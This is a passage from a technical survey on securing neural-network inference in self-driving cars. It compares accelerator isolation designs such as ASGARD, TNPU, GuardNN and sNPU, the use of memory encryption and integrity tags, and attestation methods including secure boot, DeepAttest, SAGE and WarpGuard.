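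AI-assisted discovery should make that harder to justify. One method in the standard rates an attack's feasibility by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it requires. Anthropic reports that people without expertise can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities. A 2024 assessment that assumed a kernel exploit would take an expert several months is probably out of date.

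ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers unsafe behaviour of AI in road vehicles caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors, or random hardware faults. This includes a network that overlooks pedestrians in fog and a particle strike that flips a bit in the weights. If malware flips the same bit, the problem falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering. The safety and security teams therefore need to share their results, because a safety team that assumes the approved weights are in use is relying on the security team to keep them unchanged.

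## Isolating inference from the operating system

If a car's safety is not to depend on the operating system, some other component must keep the kernel and the accelerator driver away from an inference while it runs. In some designs, a small piece of trusted software on the CPU decides who may use the accelerator. Others build the protection into the accelerator. Both approaches can keep the code and weights intact with a modest slowdown. They do less to protect the camera frame and the result, or to ensure that inference meets its deadline, mainly because most of their designers wanted to keep models and data secret on phones and cloud servers.

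### What isolation has to cover

Even if the kernel cannot access the memory that holds the weights, it can reach or replace the same data in other ways.

| What needs protection | What malware could otherwise do | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Overwrite the weights, GPU kernels, frame or result from the CPU | Remove the kernel's access to these pages |
| Command path | Write to the accelerator's registers to start, stop or change a job | Let only the protected program reach the registers |
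| Address translation | Point the accelerator to different weights | Keep the kernel from changing the accelerator's translations unchecked |
| DMA | Make another device, such as a network adapter, overwrite protected memory | Put every such device behind an IOMMU that the kernel does not control |
| State between tasks | Leave false settings for the next task, or read what the last one left | Reset the accelerator whenever it changes hands |

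Memory is harder to protect in a car than in a server with a separate graphics card. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that the CPU can't easily attack a card's own memory during a computation. The accelerators in Orin and Thor are more exposed because they share memory with the CPU.

The state an accelerator keeps between tasks is easy to overlook. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng et al., 2024) describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination that let one program read data another had left in the accelerator's local memory. A demonstration used it to listen in on someone else's conversation with a language model. For execution integrity, leftover settings matter more than leftover secrets, because a register that still holds an old address could change the next result.

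The reset needs protection too, because malware that could fake it would make a tampered accelerator look clean. The accelerator's firmware also needs protection, as the MOLE attack showed.

### ASGARD: taking an NPU away from the kernel

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim et al., 2025) protects a neural network on the Rockchip RK3588S, an ordinary Arm chip for Android devices that includes an NPU. It uses pKVM, an Android hypervisor with a small trusted part at EL2. The network runs in a protected virtual machine with its own small copy of Linux and an unmodified NPU driver. The device's main operating system, called the host, remains outside this virtual machine and may be fully compromised.

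An inference takes five steps:

1. At start-up, the bootloader verifies the hypervisor, the host kernel and a file that lists the chip's hardware addresses. Before malware in the host could act, the hypervisor claims the registers that control the IOMMUs and the NPU's reset.
2. The host loads the virtual machine, which starts only if its image has a valid signature. The virtual machine then receives the model over an encrypted connection, or unlocks a copy that it stored earlier.
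3. The virtual machine asks the hypervisor for the NPU. The hypervisor gives it the NPU's command registers, blocks the host from them, and sets the IOMMUs so that no other device can access the virtual machine's memory.
4. The host puts an input in shared memory. The virtual machine runs the network on the NPU and returns the result the same way.
5. When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor withdraws its access and resets the device.

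With the protection, an inference with MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition network, took only 2.01% longer, including the handover of the NPU. Moon and colleagues also found that ASGARD was 4.3 times as fast as the main alternative, which leaves the accelerator with the host and disguises the weights before sending them there.

Interrupts cause most of the remaining overhead. The NPU raises one whenever it reaches an operation that only the CPU can perform. The host receives the interrupt first and forwards it to the virtual machine, so delivery takes 3.7 times as long as usual. One small language network needed 38 exits to the host per inference and ran 33.88% slower. Moon and colleagues then rearranged its operations so that the CPU could do several in one go, which cut the exits to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%.

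ASGARD added about 2,200 lines of code to the trusted part of the hypervisor, which had 12,000. The TCB also includes the secure monitor, the rest of the secure world, and a 17.4-megabyte image inside the virtual machine with a Linux kernel and the NPU driver. The TCB therefore still contains an accelerator driver, but this driver is a separate copy that the host cannot change. This Linux has no networking and almost nothing else that the neural network does not need, so an attacker has far fewer ways to break in.

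Moon and colleagues wanted to prevent model theft, excluding side channels and physical attacks. Preventing theft explains some choices that would be wrong for a car. The virtual machine returns only the final labels because confidence scores could help a thief copy the model, but a car's planner may need those scores. The host may also take the NPU back at any time. The hypervisor first wipes the memory it returns, which keeps the model secret, but inference stops.

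The host also keeps control of interrupts and the NPU's clock. Malware could slow the clock or stall the inference by holding back an interrupt. It could also raise a false interrupt early, so that the next operation starts with incomplete data. Moon and colleagues discuss this as a possible way to extract weights but consider a complete attack difficult. Producing a wrong answer would be much easier. They suggest the hypervisor could check whether each interrupt is genuine.

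In a car, ASGARD would protect the program, the weights and the launch settings from direct changes by the kernel. Malware could still replace the camera frame in shared memory before the inference, delay the inference, or delete a pedestrian's bounding box afterwards.

### StrongBox, the GPU forerunner

According to Moon and colleagues, StrongBox (2022) separates protected GPU tasks from ordinary ones and uses TrustZone's hardware to keep the normal world from accessing the protected tasks' memory. Unlike ASGARD, StrongBox leaves the GPU driver entirely outside the TCB. This is possible because a driver can allocate memory and schedule jobs without seeing what the memory contains.

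However, StrongBox adds code to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip. Wang, Huang and colleagues count about 1,200 extra lines for encryption, integrity checks and access control. Normally only the chip maker can change this monitor, and StrongBox also needs changes to the GPU driver. TrustZone's memory filter also supports only a limited number of regions, in units of at least 32 kilobytes, whereas a hypervisor can protect any number of 4-kilobyte pages.

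StrongBox was tested on an Arm Mali-T624, an older GPU for phones and similar devices. MOLE later defeated this type of design through the GPU's firmware.

### Why encryption does not guarantee integrity

Page permissions do not stop Rowhammer or an attacker with physical access to the memory chips, so several accelerator designs encrypt everything that leaves the chip.

Encryption hides the data, but an attacker can still change it. In counter mode, a common method, the hardware combines the data P with a secret, random-looking string of bits, the pad, to produce the encrypted data C:

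C = P ⊕ pad

The symbol ⊕ means flipping each bit of P where the pad has a 1. Decryption applies the same pad again, so if an attacker flips one bit of C, only that bit of P is wrong after decryption. Someone who knows where a weight is stored could flip its top exponent bit and turn 0.5 into 32,768 without knowing the key or the weight. Other encryption methods scramble a whole block when one bit changes. That makes a targeted change much harder, but the accelerator still computes with the scrambled weights.

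To detect changes, the hardware stores a tag with each block of data. The tag is a message authentication code (MAC), a short number that only someone with the secret key can calculate:

tag = MAC(key, data, address, version)

When the accelerator reads the block, it recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one. An altered bit gives a different tag. Because the address is part of the calculation, an attacker can't swap two valid blocks, such as the weights of two layers, without being detected. These tags would also catch Rowhammer flips, including the double and triple flips that ECC cannot correct.

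The version number prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could save a block and its tag and restore both later, and the old pair would still match. If the hardware increases the version at every write, the old tag no longer matches the current version.

However, an attacker who can roll back the data could also roll back a version number stored next to it. Processors such as Intel's early SGX chips solve this with a tree of counters. Each level of the tree authenticates the one below, and the top level stays inside the chip. A single read from memory may require several more reads to check the counters. *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) simulated this method on two NPUs and found that it slowed inference by an average of 21.1% on one and 17.3% on the other.

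### TNPU: one version number for a whole layer

A CPU needs so many counters because nobody can predict which memory an ordinary program will write next. A neural network, however, usually reads and writes large blocks in an order that the compiler fixes in advance. For instance, all the numbers in a layer's output normally change together and equally often, so they can share one version number.

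The weights do not change during inference. A conventional design would need a counter for each 64-byte block, or about 3.1 million counters for Volvo's planned 200 megabytes of weights. TNPU instead uses one unchanging version number for each layer's weights. Across the 14 networks that Lee and colleagues tested, the complete list of version numbers took up 1.3 kilobytes on average and at most 7.5.

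TNPU keeps this list in a small area of memory that a conventional counter tree protects. A trusted program on the CPU, running in an SGX-like enclave, controls the NPU. To load a layer's input, the program sends the NPU the expected version number. The NPU reads the blocks, checks each tag against that version, and aborts if any tag doesn't match. When the layer is finished, the program increases the output's version number and the NPU writes the output with new tags. If a layer is too large for the NPU's internal memory, the program processes it in tiles, each with its own version number until the layer is complete.

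The operating system still manages the page tables. To prevent it from redirecting the NPU, the chip keeps a separate list of which enclave owns each page of physical memory. The hardware checks every new address translation against this list, so the NPU will not use a false page table entry written by the kernel.

This reduced the slowdown to 9.0% on the smaller simulated NPU and 8.6% on the larger one. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from the tags, which add eight bytes to every 64. Lee and colleagues estimate that the extra circuits would take up 0.035% of the area of a Samsung phone chip, but they did not build such a chip.

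TNPU's trusted computing base consists of the chip, the application in its enclave and the NPU driver in another enclave. Lee and colleagues exclude side channels and do not guarantee availability, because the operating system still schedules the CPU and the NPU. If malware tampered with memory, TNPU would abort the inference and leave the planner without bounding boxes for that frame, which is safer than giving it false ones if the car has a fallback.

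### GuardNN: trusting only the accelerator

GuardNN works in a similar way but removes the CPU from the trusted computing base altogether. The accelerator counts how many inputs it has received and how many times it has written results for the current input. These two counts form the version number for everything it writes. The untrusted CPU uses the order of the layers to work out which version the accelerator should read next.

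If the CPU supplies a wrong version number, the accelerator decrypts the data into nonsense but reveals no secrets. If integrity protection is on, the tag check should also fail. A verifier would also see in the accelerator's signed record of instructions that the CPU had supplied the wrong number.

Hua and colleagues reduced the overhead further by matching the size of the protected blocks to the accelerator's data transfers. Their FPGA accelerator writes 512 bytes at a time, so one tag can cover 512 bytes instead of 64. In simulation, encryption and integrity checks together increased memory traffic by 2.4%, compared with 35.3% for a method based on Intel's.

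GuardNN's FPGA prototype encrypts data without checking its integrity, so it would not detect the flipped exponent bit described above. Hua and colleagues also simulated a version with integrity checks, and its slowdown of roughly 5% is a better estimate for a car. The prototype's FPGA also had no secure way to prove to a remote user which circuit it had loaded, so they present the prototype mainly as a demonstration that the design works.

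GuardNN's input counter prevents malware from restoring old data in the accelerator's memory, but not from submitting an old camera frame as a new input, because the counter would increase as usual.

### sNPU: separating tasks inside the accelerator

Encryption and tags protect data outside the chip, but an accelerator has to decrypt data to compute with it. This matters if several programs use the accelerator at once, as in Feng and colleagues' example of a car that runs a network for detecting occupied space alongside in-vehicle entertainment.

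The sNPU design adds protection at three places in an NPU. Registers in front of the DMA engine hold the range of memory that the current task may use, and the NPU checks each request against them. Every line of the scratchpad, the NPU's fast internal memory, has an extra bit that shows whether its data belongs to a secure task. Messages between the NPU's cores carry a similar mark, and a secure core rejects messages from ordinary cores.

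In a core's own scratchpad, an ordinary task may overwrite a secure line, but the line then loses its secure mark and the secure task can no longer read it. Malware could therefore destroy intermediate results but not make the secure task compute with false ones. In the scratchpad that several cores share, ordinary tasks cannot write to secure lines.

A small trusted program, the NPU Monitor, checks the code of each secure task and sets the registers. It also checks which cores the driver has assigned, because a compromised driver could otherwise place a hostile task between two cores that exchange intermediate results. The monitor has 12,854 lines of code, most of them for cryptography, while the driver for one NVIDIA accelerator has more than 630,000. The trusted computing base also includes the chip, its most privileged firmware and the other software in the secure world.

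Feng and colleagues built a prototype from an open-source RISC-V chip design and simulated it on FPGAs with six networks. They measured no slowdown from the protection. A conventional IOMMU reduced performance by 10% to 20%, because it translates addresses page by page and often has to fetch a translation from memory. Clearing and restoring the scratchpad at every task switch reduced performance by up to about 25%.

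sNPU does not encrypt memory, and its designers exclude physical attacks and side channels. They present it as an addition to designs such as TNPU. The driver and scheduler remain untrusted, so malware could still postpone a secure task.

### Separating the driving software with a hypervisor

ASGARD uses a hypervisor to isolate one neural network. A manufacturer could instead put all the driving software in one virtual machine, and infotainment, Wi-Fi and apps in others. The hypervisor's stage-2 page tables would confine each virtual machine to its own memory, and the IOMMU would confine the devices it controls to that same memory. The partitions in DriveOS allow this kind of arrangement.

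This makes it harder for malware to reach the driving software but does not protect inference if the malware gets there. The TCB still includes the hypervisor, the driving guest's kernel and that guest's part of the accelerator driver. The strength of the boundary also depends on which messages may cross it. In 2017, Keen Lab got from Tesla's infotainment system to Autopilot even though the two ran on separate computers, a stronger separation than a hypervisor provides.

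Sharing the accelerator between guests weakens the boundary further. A hypervisor can give the whole device to one guest, as ASGARD does, or let several guests send requests to a server that controls it, as DriveOS does for the GPU. Moon and colleagues note that the second approach allows more sharing but makes it hard to isolate the guests' work inside the accelerator. It also adds the server to the TCB.

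A manufacturer could combine the two ideas by giving the inference its own virtual machine within the driving computer. To protect deadlines as well, the hypervisor would have to take over some tasks that ASGARD leaves to the host. Moon and colleagues left power and clock management out of the trusted part to keep it small. They estimate that including them would have added 6,000 and 7,000 lines of code, nearly doubling the size of the trusted part.

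The virtual machine would also need guaranteed time on the CPU. One option is to reserve a CPU core for it, as in LEAP, a 2022 design for Arm chips. Moon and colleagues criticise this as wasteful on a phone, where the core would often be idle. A car runs its networks continuously, so a reserved core would be idle less often. Reserving a core would also make the timing more predictable.

### Which designs could a manufacturer use?

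The table compares the designs. The slowdowns come from different networks and platforms, so small differences between them mean little.

| Design | Tested on | What must be trustworthy | Slowdown | Main gaps for a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASGARD | Rockchip phone and tablet chip | Chip, hypervisor, secure world, small Linux with NPU driver | 2.0% (MobileNetV1) | Input, result, delays, Rowhammer |
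| GuardNN, encryption only | Xilinx FPGA | Accelerator | Up to 3.1% | Altered data, delays |
| GuardNN with integrity | Simulator | Accelerator | About 5% (VGG) | False input, delays |
| TNPU | Simulator | Chip, NPU driver and application in enclaves | 9.0% and 8.6% | Sensor path, delays |
| sNPU | RISC-V design simulated on FPGAs | Chip, firmware, secure-world software | None measured | Delays, Rowhammer |

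Of these designs, only ASGARD works on an existing chip. A manufacturer could in principle add something like it through a software update, after adapting the IOMMU and reset code to its own chip. The chip supplier might also have to cooperate, since it normally provides the hypervisor. GuardNN, TNPU and sNPU need changes to the accelerator. Tesla and Rivian could make such changes in a future chip because they design their own, while Volvo would depend on NVIDIA.

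Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs, 17 of which are for chips that combine the CPU and accelerator, as in cars. Of those 17, eleven rely mainly on trusted software on the CPU, five put the protection in the accelerator, and one combines the two. The researchers recommend building protection into the accelerator for companies that make accelerators, and using software on the CPU for companies that can't change the chips they use.

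Few of the designs are easy to move to another platform. Forty-three of the 51 support only one type of accelerator, and only 12 have public source code. A car that runs some networks on a GPU and others on a smaller accelerator might need two separate protection systems.

These systems would also need compatible memory protection. Wang, Huang and colleagues simulated nine language models on an NPU whose memory protection used larger blocks than the CPU's. Because of this mismatch, every exchange of data required extra checks and re-encryption, which made text generation take 40% to 45% longer. Halos Core transfers camera frames directly between accelerators, and this would be hard to keep if each accelerator protected memory differently.

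More than half of the surveyed designs, including ASGARD and sNPU, lack some of the memory encryption they would need against physical attacks. In a car, such attacks would come mostly from owners, thieves and workshops. Timing is the bigger gap, and most of the designs treat it as a separate problem. AvaGPU is one of the few exceptions.

### NVIDIA's data-centre protection

NVIDIA already sells GPUs with this kind of protection for data centres. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works on the H100. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine that the CPU protects from the cloud provider, using technology from Intel or AMD. When the GPU starts, a security processor checks the signatures on its firmware. The GPU then proves its identity with a key that NVIDIA built into the chip, and agrees on encryption keys with the virtual machine.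 From then on, the two encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange over the PCIe link.

The protected virtual machine contains the GPU driver and fully controls the GPU, so malware that took over the kernel inside it could change an inference just as it could without the protection. Gu and colleagues also write that the system does not address availability, since whoever controls the server can stop the work at any time. Much of the firmware is secret, so outsiders can't easily evaluate the protection.

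Confidential computing can slow inference only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss of about 1% to 3% for language models on the newer B200 when the software was well configured. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test the security. Launching a GPU kernel took about 12 microseconds longer, so a network with 181 launches would take about 2.2 ms longer per inference, a noticeable part of a 50 ms deadline. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of launches and submitting it once. In a test with 181 launches, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

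It is unclear whether any current automotive chip has an equivalent. DriveOS runs CUDA and TensorRT in the ordinary guest, which suggests that inference normally depends on the guest's kernel, though NVIDIA could have a feature that it describes only to manufacturers. Tesla's Hardware 4 has security processors, but such processors often only check software at start-up and store keys, so their presence does not show whether Hardware 4 can isolate inference.

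The data-centre system would need substantial changes for a car anyway, because it protects a GPU that has its own memory and connects over PCIe. On Orin and Thor, the CPU and GPU share memory, which the system would have to divide between trusted and untrusted software. Arm has an extension for this, the Confidential Compute Architecture, but Moon and colleagues reported in 2025 that no hardware with it was available.

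### A protected path for camera frames

All these designs protect a frame only once it is in protected memory. The operating system normally controls where the camera writes each frame, and it can change the pixels before inference begins. If the protected program calculates a tag at that point, the tag confirms only that the frame has not changed since, so the network would still process a false frame if malware had already replaced the original.

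Lee and colleagues recognise this problem but do not solve it. They assume that sensors encrypt and authenticate their own data, and that a trusted program on the CPU prepares it for the NPU. Feng and colleagues report that modern phone chips can send camera data directly to secure memory. These two approaches are also the main options for a car.

In the first, the camera would calculate a tag over the pixels and a frame number, using a key it shares only with the protected program. Malware could not alter the frame without invalidating the tag, and the program could detect a replayed frame by its old number. This would also stop the attacker Jha and colleagues imagined, who connects a device to the camera cable. However, the camera would need a cryptographic circuit, and a workshop that replaced the camera would need a secure way to install a new key.

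Checking the tags should take little time. Asad and Grunseid measured about 0.1 nanoseconds per byte for encrypting and authenticating large transfers on their server. At that rate, one CPU core would take 0.6 ms to check a 6-megabyte frame and 4.2 ms to check one frame from each of seven cameras. A car's CPU might be slower, but a dedicated circuit could do the work instead.

In the second option, a trusted hypervisor would control the camera interface and its IOMMU tables, so that frames could go only to protected memory. This would work with existing cameras but would not detect tampering on the cable. It would also add the code that operates the camera interface to the TCB. If the ordinary kernel could still change the camera's exposure, it could make the image almost black without altering any pixels in memory.

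Software usually corrects, crops and resizes a frame before the network receives it, and these steps need protection too. Hua and colleagues suggest doing many of them on the accelerator as matrix multiplications, so that the CPU would not perform them. Some driving networks also use the car's speed and rate of turn, which often arrive over the CAN bus. CAN messages have no cryptographic tag unless the manufacturer adds one.

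## Attesting which code ran

Isolation cannot help if the protected environment starts with the wrong software. Attestation provides evidence of what a computer has loaded or executed. A component called the prover collects and signs the evidence, and a verifier compares it with what the manufacturer approved. The prover can collect evidence when the computer starts, when a neural network loads, or while the network runs. Later evidence can reveal attacks that earlier evidence misses, but collecting it takes more computing time.

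### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot prevents a computer from starting unapproved software. On Jetson boards with Orin and Thor chips, it begins with the boot ROM, which is code built permanently into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the boot ROM checks the bootloader's signature against the manufacturer's public keys. Fuses in the chip store a hash of these keys, and nobody can reset the fuses once they are set. A hash is a short value calculated from data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible.

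The fuse-based checks end at the bootloader. A different set of keys protects later stages, and the manufacturer must enable that protection separately. Without it, a genuine bootloader could start an altered kernel. Thor supports 16 signing keys, and the manufacturer can revoke 15 of them, for instance after a leak.

Measured boot doesn't block anything, but it leaves a record. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the hash to a register in a trusted platform module (TPM). The measurements cover the bootloaders, firmware and kernel, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM*. Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, only extend it:

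new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. If malware has replaced the kernel, an earlier stage measures the replacement before it runs, and the replacement cannot restore the approved value afterwards. The TPM can sign the final value together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so malware cannot pass off an old report as new. Many TPMs are separate chips, but NVIDIA offers one for Jetson that runs as a program in the secure world, so its evidence is only as trustworthy as the software there.

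Neither method covers what happens after start-up, and voltage glitching can make a chip skip a signature check.

### FPGA configurations and accelerator firmware

On an FPGA, the start-up checks must also cover the bitstream, because this file determines the circuit. Altera's *Vendor Authorized Boot (FPGA-First) Tutorial Example Design User Guide* describes a chip whose built-in security processor authenticates the bitstream at power-on, with further checks until the Linux kernel loads. The security processor can also send signed measurements of the bitstream to an external verifier, according to Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025).

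A clean start is not enough if the operating system can load a different bitstream later. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Secure bitstream programming from Linux* explains how to load one from Linux on one family of chips and lists authentication as one of several options. If the chip also accepts unauthenticated files, malware in the kernel could replace the whole accelerator while the car is running.

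Secure boot may not check every part of a start-up file. One secure boot mode of AMD's Versal chips does not authenticate the file's header, so the chip ignores any security settings there and reads them from its fuses, according to AMD's *Secure Boot Flow*. Microchip's PolarFire chips store hashes of their configuration and can check the configuration against them. Microchip's *Design Integrity With PolarFire® FPGAs* also mentions an attack in which a manipulated bitstream bypassed secure boot and allowed malware to persist.

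The MOLE attack on Arm's Mali GPUs showed that accelerator firmware can escape the start-up checks in a similar way. In FAARM, Hasan's proposed defence, the secure monitor checks the firmware's signature and compares the version number in a signed manifest with a stored counter before locking the firmware's memory.

In a software emulation, FAARM's monitor rejected all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version. The published procedure accepts only versions newer than the last one it accepted. Taken literally, it would reject the current firmware the second time the GPU started, so a real implementation would also have to accept the same version again. FAARM works best on chips that can lock the firmware's memory in hardware. Hasan acknowledges that a software lock cannot fully prevent tampering while the power is switched off and on.

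### DeepAttest: a fingerprint in the weights

Authentic firmware can still run a network with altered weights. In 2019, Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepAttest*, proposed hiding a fingerprint in the weights and checking it inside a TEE. The manufacturer first chooses a fingerprint f for each device and a secret matrix X. It then trains the finished network a little further to minimise:

L = L₀ + γ × mean((f − Xw)²)

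L₀ measures the network's ordinary errors, w contains averages of the weights in selected layers, and γ determines how strongly training favours the fingerprint. Training produces a network in which Xw is close to f. Adding the fingerprint hardly affected accuracy. For example, MobileNet's fell from 85.83% to 85.75%, while VGG16's rose slightly.

To check a network, a program in the TEE copies the marked weights, calculates Xw and converts the result into a short code. If any bit of the code is wrong, the network is not allowed to run. The check runs when the network starts, when the operating system reports a change to its memory, and at intervals set by a trusted timer. If malware controls the kernel, only the timer reliably triggers the check.

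Checking once every 100 images increased inference time by an average of 7.2% on a CPU with SGX and 4.4% on a simulated GPU with a TEE. At 20 frames per second, 100 images take five seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 140 metres. Malware could alter the weights after one check and restore them before the next.

The fingerprint also covers only the marked layers, which made up 10% to 13% of each model, so a change elsewhere would go unnoticed. Even in those layers, a very small change may leave every bit of the fingerprint correct. These gaps matter less for Chen and colleagues' main purpose, letting device makers control which networks their customers run.

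A hash or MAC over all the weights would be stricter. At the 0.1 nanoseconds per byte that Asad and Grunseid measured on a server, checking 200 megabytes would take 20 milliseconds. A car could run this check every few seconds but hardly for every frame. One check at load time would be enough if isolation kept the kernel away from the weights afterward.

### SAGE: checking GPU code with a stopwatch

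*SAGE* checks code on GPUs that have no attestation hardware. A verifier in an SGX enclave on the CPU sends the GPU an unpredictable number. A program on the GPU uses this number to calculate a checksum over its own code, and must return the correct checksum within a time limit.

An attacker could alter the program but keep a clean copy for the checksum to read. The altered program would then need extra instructions to redirect each read to the copy. The checksum is designed to occupy the entire GPU, so these instructions would cause a delay. On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the alarm threshold was 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single no-op instruction to the checksum's loop increased the time to at least 0.4966 seconds, just above the threshold.

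Once the GPU passes the check, its program hashes the GPU kernel that will run next. If the enclave confirms the hash, the program calls that kernel directly, so the scheduler cannot start another one in between.

The checksum procedure would be hard to use in a moving car because it would occupy the GPU for half a second, or ten frames, and must start again before another GPU kernel runs. The CPU also took between 22 and 102 seconds to calculate the expected answer, although it could do so in advance. The verifier also needs the GPU's clock speed, because malware could secretly raise the speed to gain time for extra instructions.

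SAGE is designed for a machine with a malicious operating system, but its security still depends on the GPU driver and CUDA being uncompromised. Malware in a self-driving car's operating system could control both. The prototype's enclave also requires an Intel processor.

### Control-flow attestation

SAGE would not detect an attacker later making approved code run in the wrong order. Control-flow attestation checks for this by recording the path a program takes through its code. The verifier starts with a graph of the program. Each node is a basic block, meaning instructions that always run one after another, and each edge is a permitted jump between blocks.

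*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The verifier sends a fresh number, and a trusted component on the device logs the jumps the program makes as it runs. The component then signs the log, the program's code and the number. The verifier checks the signature and examines the path in the log.

Early systems sent only a short hash of the path. However, recovering the path from the hash is impractical if a program makes many jumps, so most recent systems send the log itself. Logging slows the program down, and many designs use custom hardware to reduce the slowdown. *RunPBA* (2025) instead uses security features that some commercial microcontrollers already have.

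All of this assumes a program with one or a few threads. A GPU runs thousands at once, and a separate log for each thread would quickly fill its memory.

### How WarpGuard works

WarpGuard, published in July 2026, attests the CPU and GPU parts of a program together. It takes advantage of the way NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The active threads in a warp all execute the same instruction at the same time, so one log entry can represent all of them. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe the following steps:

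1. Before the program goes into use, WarpGuard builds a graph of permitted paths for the CPU program and for each GPU kernel, and identifies each graph by a hash. For every place in the CPU program that launches a GPU kernel, a policy lists the permitted GPU kernel and launch configuration.
2. When the CPU program launches a GPU kernel, the prover records the GPU kernel's hash, its launch configuration, the launch site and a counter.
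3. As the GPU kernel runs, one thread in each warp makes a 16-byte entry whenever the warp enters a new basic block. If the threads of a warp take different branches, the GPU runs these groups in turn, and each group makes its own entries.
4. The prover sends the entries to the verifier in batches, labelled with the counter from the launch.
5. The verifier checks that the CPU program followed its graph, that each launch matched the policy for its launch site, and that each warp followed the graph of the GPU kernel it was running.

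The counter links each GPU path to a particular launch. Without this link, the verifier could tell that a GPU kernel ran correctly but not whether the CPU program should have launched it at that point.

The prototype automates only part of step 5. It verifies the GPU paths but collects the CPU paths without verifying them, and a person must compare the launch records with the policies.

### Tests on a Jetson Orin Nano

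Lindenmeier and colleagues ran eight neural networks with TensorRT on a Jetson Orin Nano, a much less powerful board than the Orin computers in cars. Recording every basic block made the networks run between 15.5 and 120 times slower. Recording only the entry into each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times, but could miss execution being diverted within a function.

ResNet-50 slowed down the least, to 20.5 images per second. If it processed one image at a time, each would take about 49 ms, leaving only about 1 ms of a 50 ms deadline for the rest of the work. With function-level entries, it reached 82.1 images per second, or about 12 ms per image.

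YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, processed only 0.22 images per second with block-level entries. Each launch produced 1.2 million entries, compared with at most 42,000 for six of the eight networks. The prover could not forward the entries fast enough, and the verifier ran out of CPU capacity. Judging by the figures, YOLOv3-Tiny normally processed about 26 images per second. Even the smallest function-level slowdown, 1.9 times, would reduce this to 14, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 20 images per second.

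In other benchmarks, most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the logging code, so purpose-built hardware could be much faster. Tracing hardware already exists for Arm CPUs, and Lindenmeier and colleagues cite overheads below 5% for this kind of CPU tracing. They know of no public equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs.

They also reproduced the return-address attack of Guo, Zhang and Yang. A GPU kernel called a function that added 1 to a number, and an oversized input overwrote the function's return address, so the GPU jumped to a function that added 10. The second function was part of the approved program, so a check for unknown blocks found nothing wrong. However, the graph had no edge from the end of the first function to the second, so the verifier detected the jump.

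For this test, the researchers added an unexecuted call to the second function so that WarpGuard would include that function in its logging. A jump into code without logging would produce no entries of its own. The verifier might still detect a gap if the GPU kernel later returned to its normal path, but the experiment did not test this.

### A worked example: the wrong approved network

Suppose a robot's CPU program has two launch sites. Site 1 should launch an obstacle detector with hash A, and site 2 a navigation network with hash B. The manufacturer has approved both networks. An attacker exploits a flaw in the program to make site 1 launch the navigation network, which usually reports no obstacle.

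| Check | What the verifier finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CPU path | The program reaches site 1 by a permitted route | Pass |
| Hash | B belongs to an approved GPU kernel | Pass |
| Launch policy | Site 1 permits A, but B ran there | **Fail** |
| GPU path | The navigation network follows its own graph | Pass |

If an attacker substitutes one network for another without altering either, the hash check still passes. SAGE's hash would also match if its verifier accepted any approved GPU kernel. Only the policy connects the network to its intended task. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain how WarpGuard would detect this substitution but did not test whether it does.

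The policy works here because each network has its own launch site. A car's software might instead choose between a motorway network and a parking network and launch either from the same line of code. The policy for that site would have to permit both, so the verifier could detect malware swapping one for the other only if it also had trustworthy information about the situation, such as the car's speed.

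The example also treats a network as a single GPU kernel with its own code. Running a network usually takes many kernel launches, and two networks with the same structure can use the same kernels with different weights. Their hashes and launch configurations would then be identical, so the verifier could not tell the networks apart.

### Altered weights and untrustworthy evidence

The verifier would also miss changes to individual weights, because a GPU kernel that multiplies weights by inputs runs the same instructions whatever their values. Changed weights may alter the path later, for instance when the program discards a box because its confidence score is too low. But the graph permits both keeping and discarding a box, so the verifier would accept either path. WarpGuard therefore needs a separate check of the weights.

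WarpGuard's hash of the GPU code may also have gaps. The prototype calculates it from the position and opcode of each instruction, although the paper also says that it covers all instruction bytes. An opcode normally specifies only the operation, such as "add" or "compare". If the hash leaves out the numbers in the instructions, an attacker could change a confidence threshold without changing the hash. The prototype uses FNV-1a, a fast hash function that was not designed to stop attackers from crafting different code with the same hash. A production version could fix both problems by applying a cryptographic hash to the complete code.

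Protecting the evidence itself would be harder, because malware in the operating system's kernel could forge it. A hijacked GPU kernel might do this without the operating system's help, because it can access the memory that holds the log. Sending smaller batches gives an attacker less time to change the entries but does not rule out tampering.

In CARAMEL, a design by Lengert and colleagues for small microcontrollers, a circuit records the program's jumps and sends the log through a communication port reserved for this purpose, so malware cannot withhold it. The log has two parts, so one can fill while the verifier examines the other. If both are full and the verifier has not replied, trusted code pauses the program. A comparable system for a driving computer would need tracing hardware in the GPU as well as the CPU.

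### What a verifier in the car would have to do

A remote verifier is poorly suited to a moving car. YOLOv3-Tiny's 1.2 million log entries take up about 19 megabytes per launch. At 20 frames per second, even one launch per frame would produce around 3 gigabits per second, far more than a car could reliably send over a mobile network. Smaller logs would still face network delays, and a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres during a 100 ms delay. In a tunnel, the verifier's replies might not arrive at all. Pausing the program until a reply arrives, as CARAMEL does, would stop the driving software while the car was moving.

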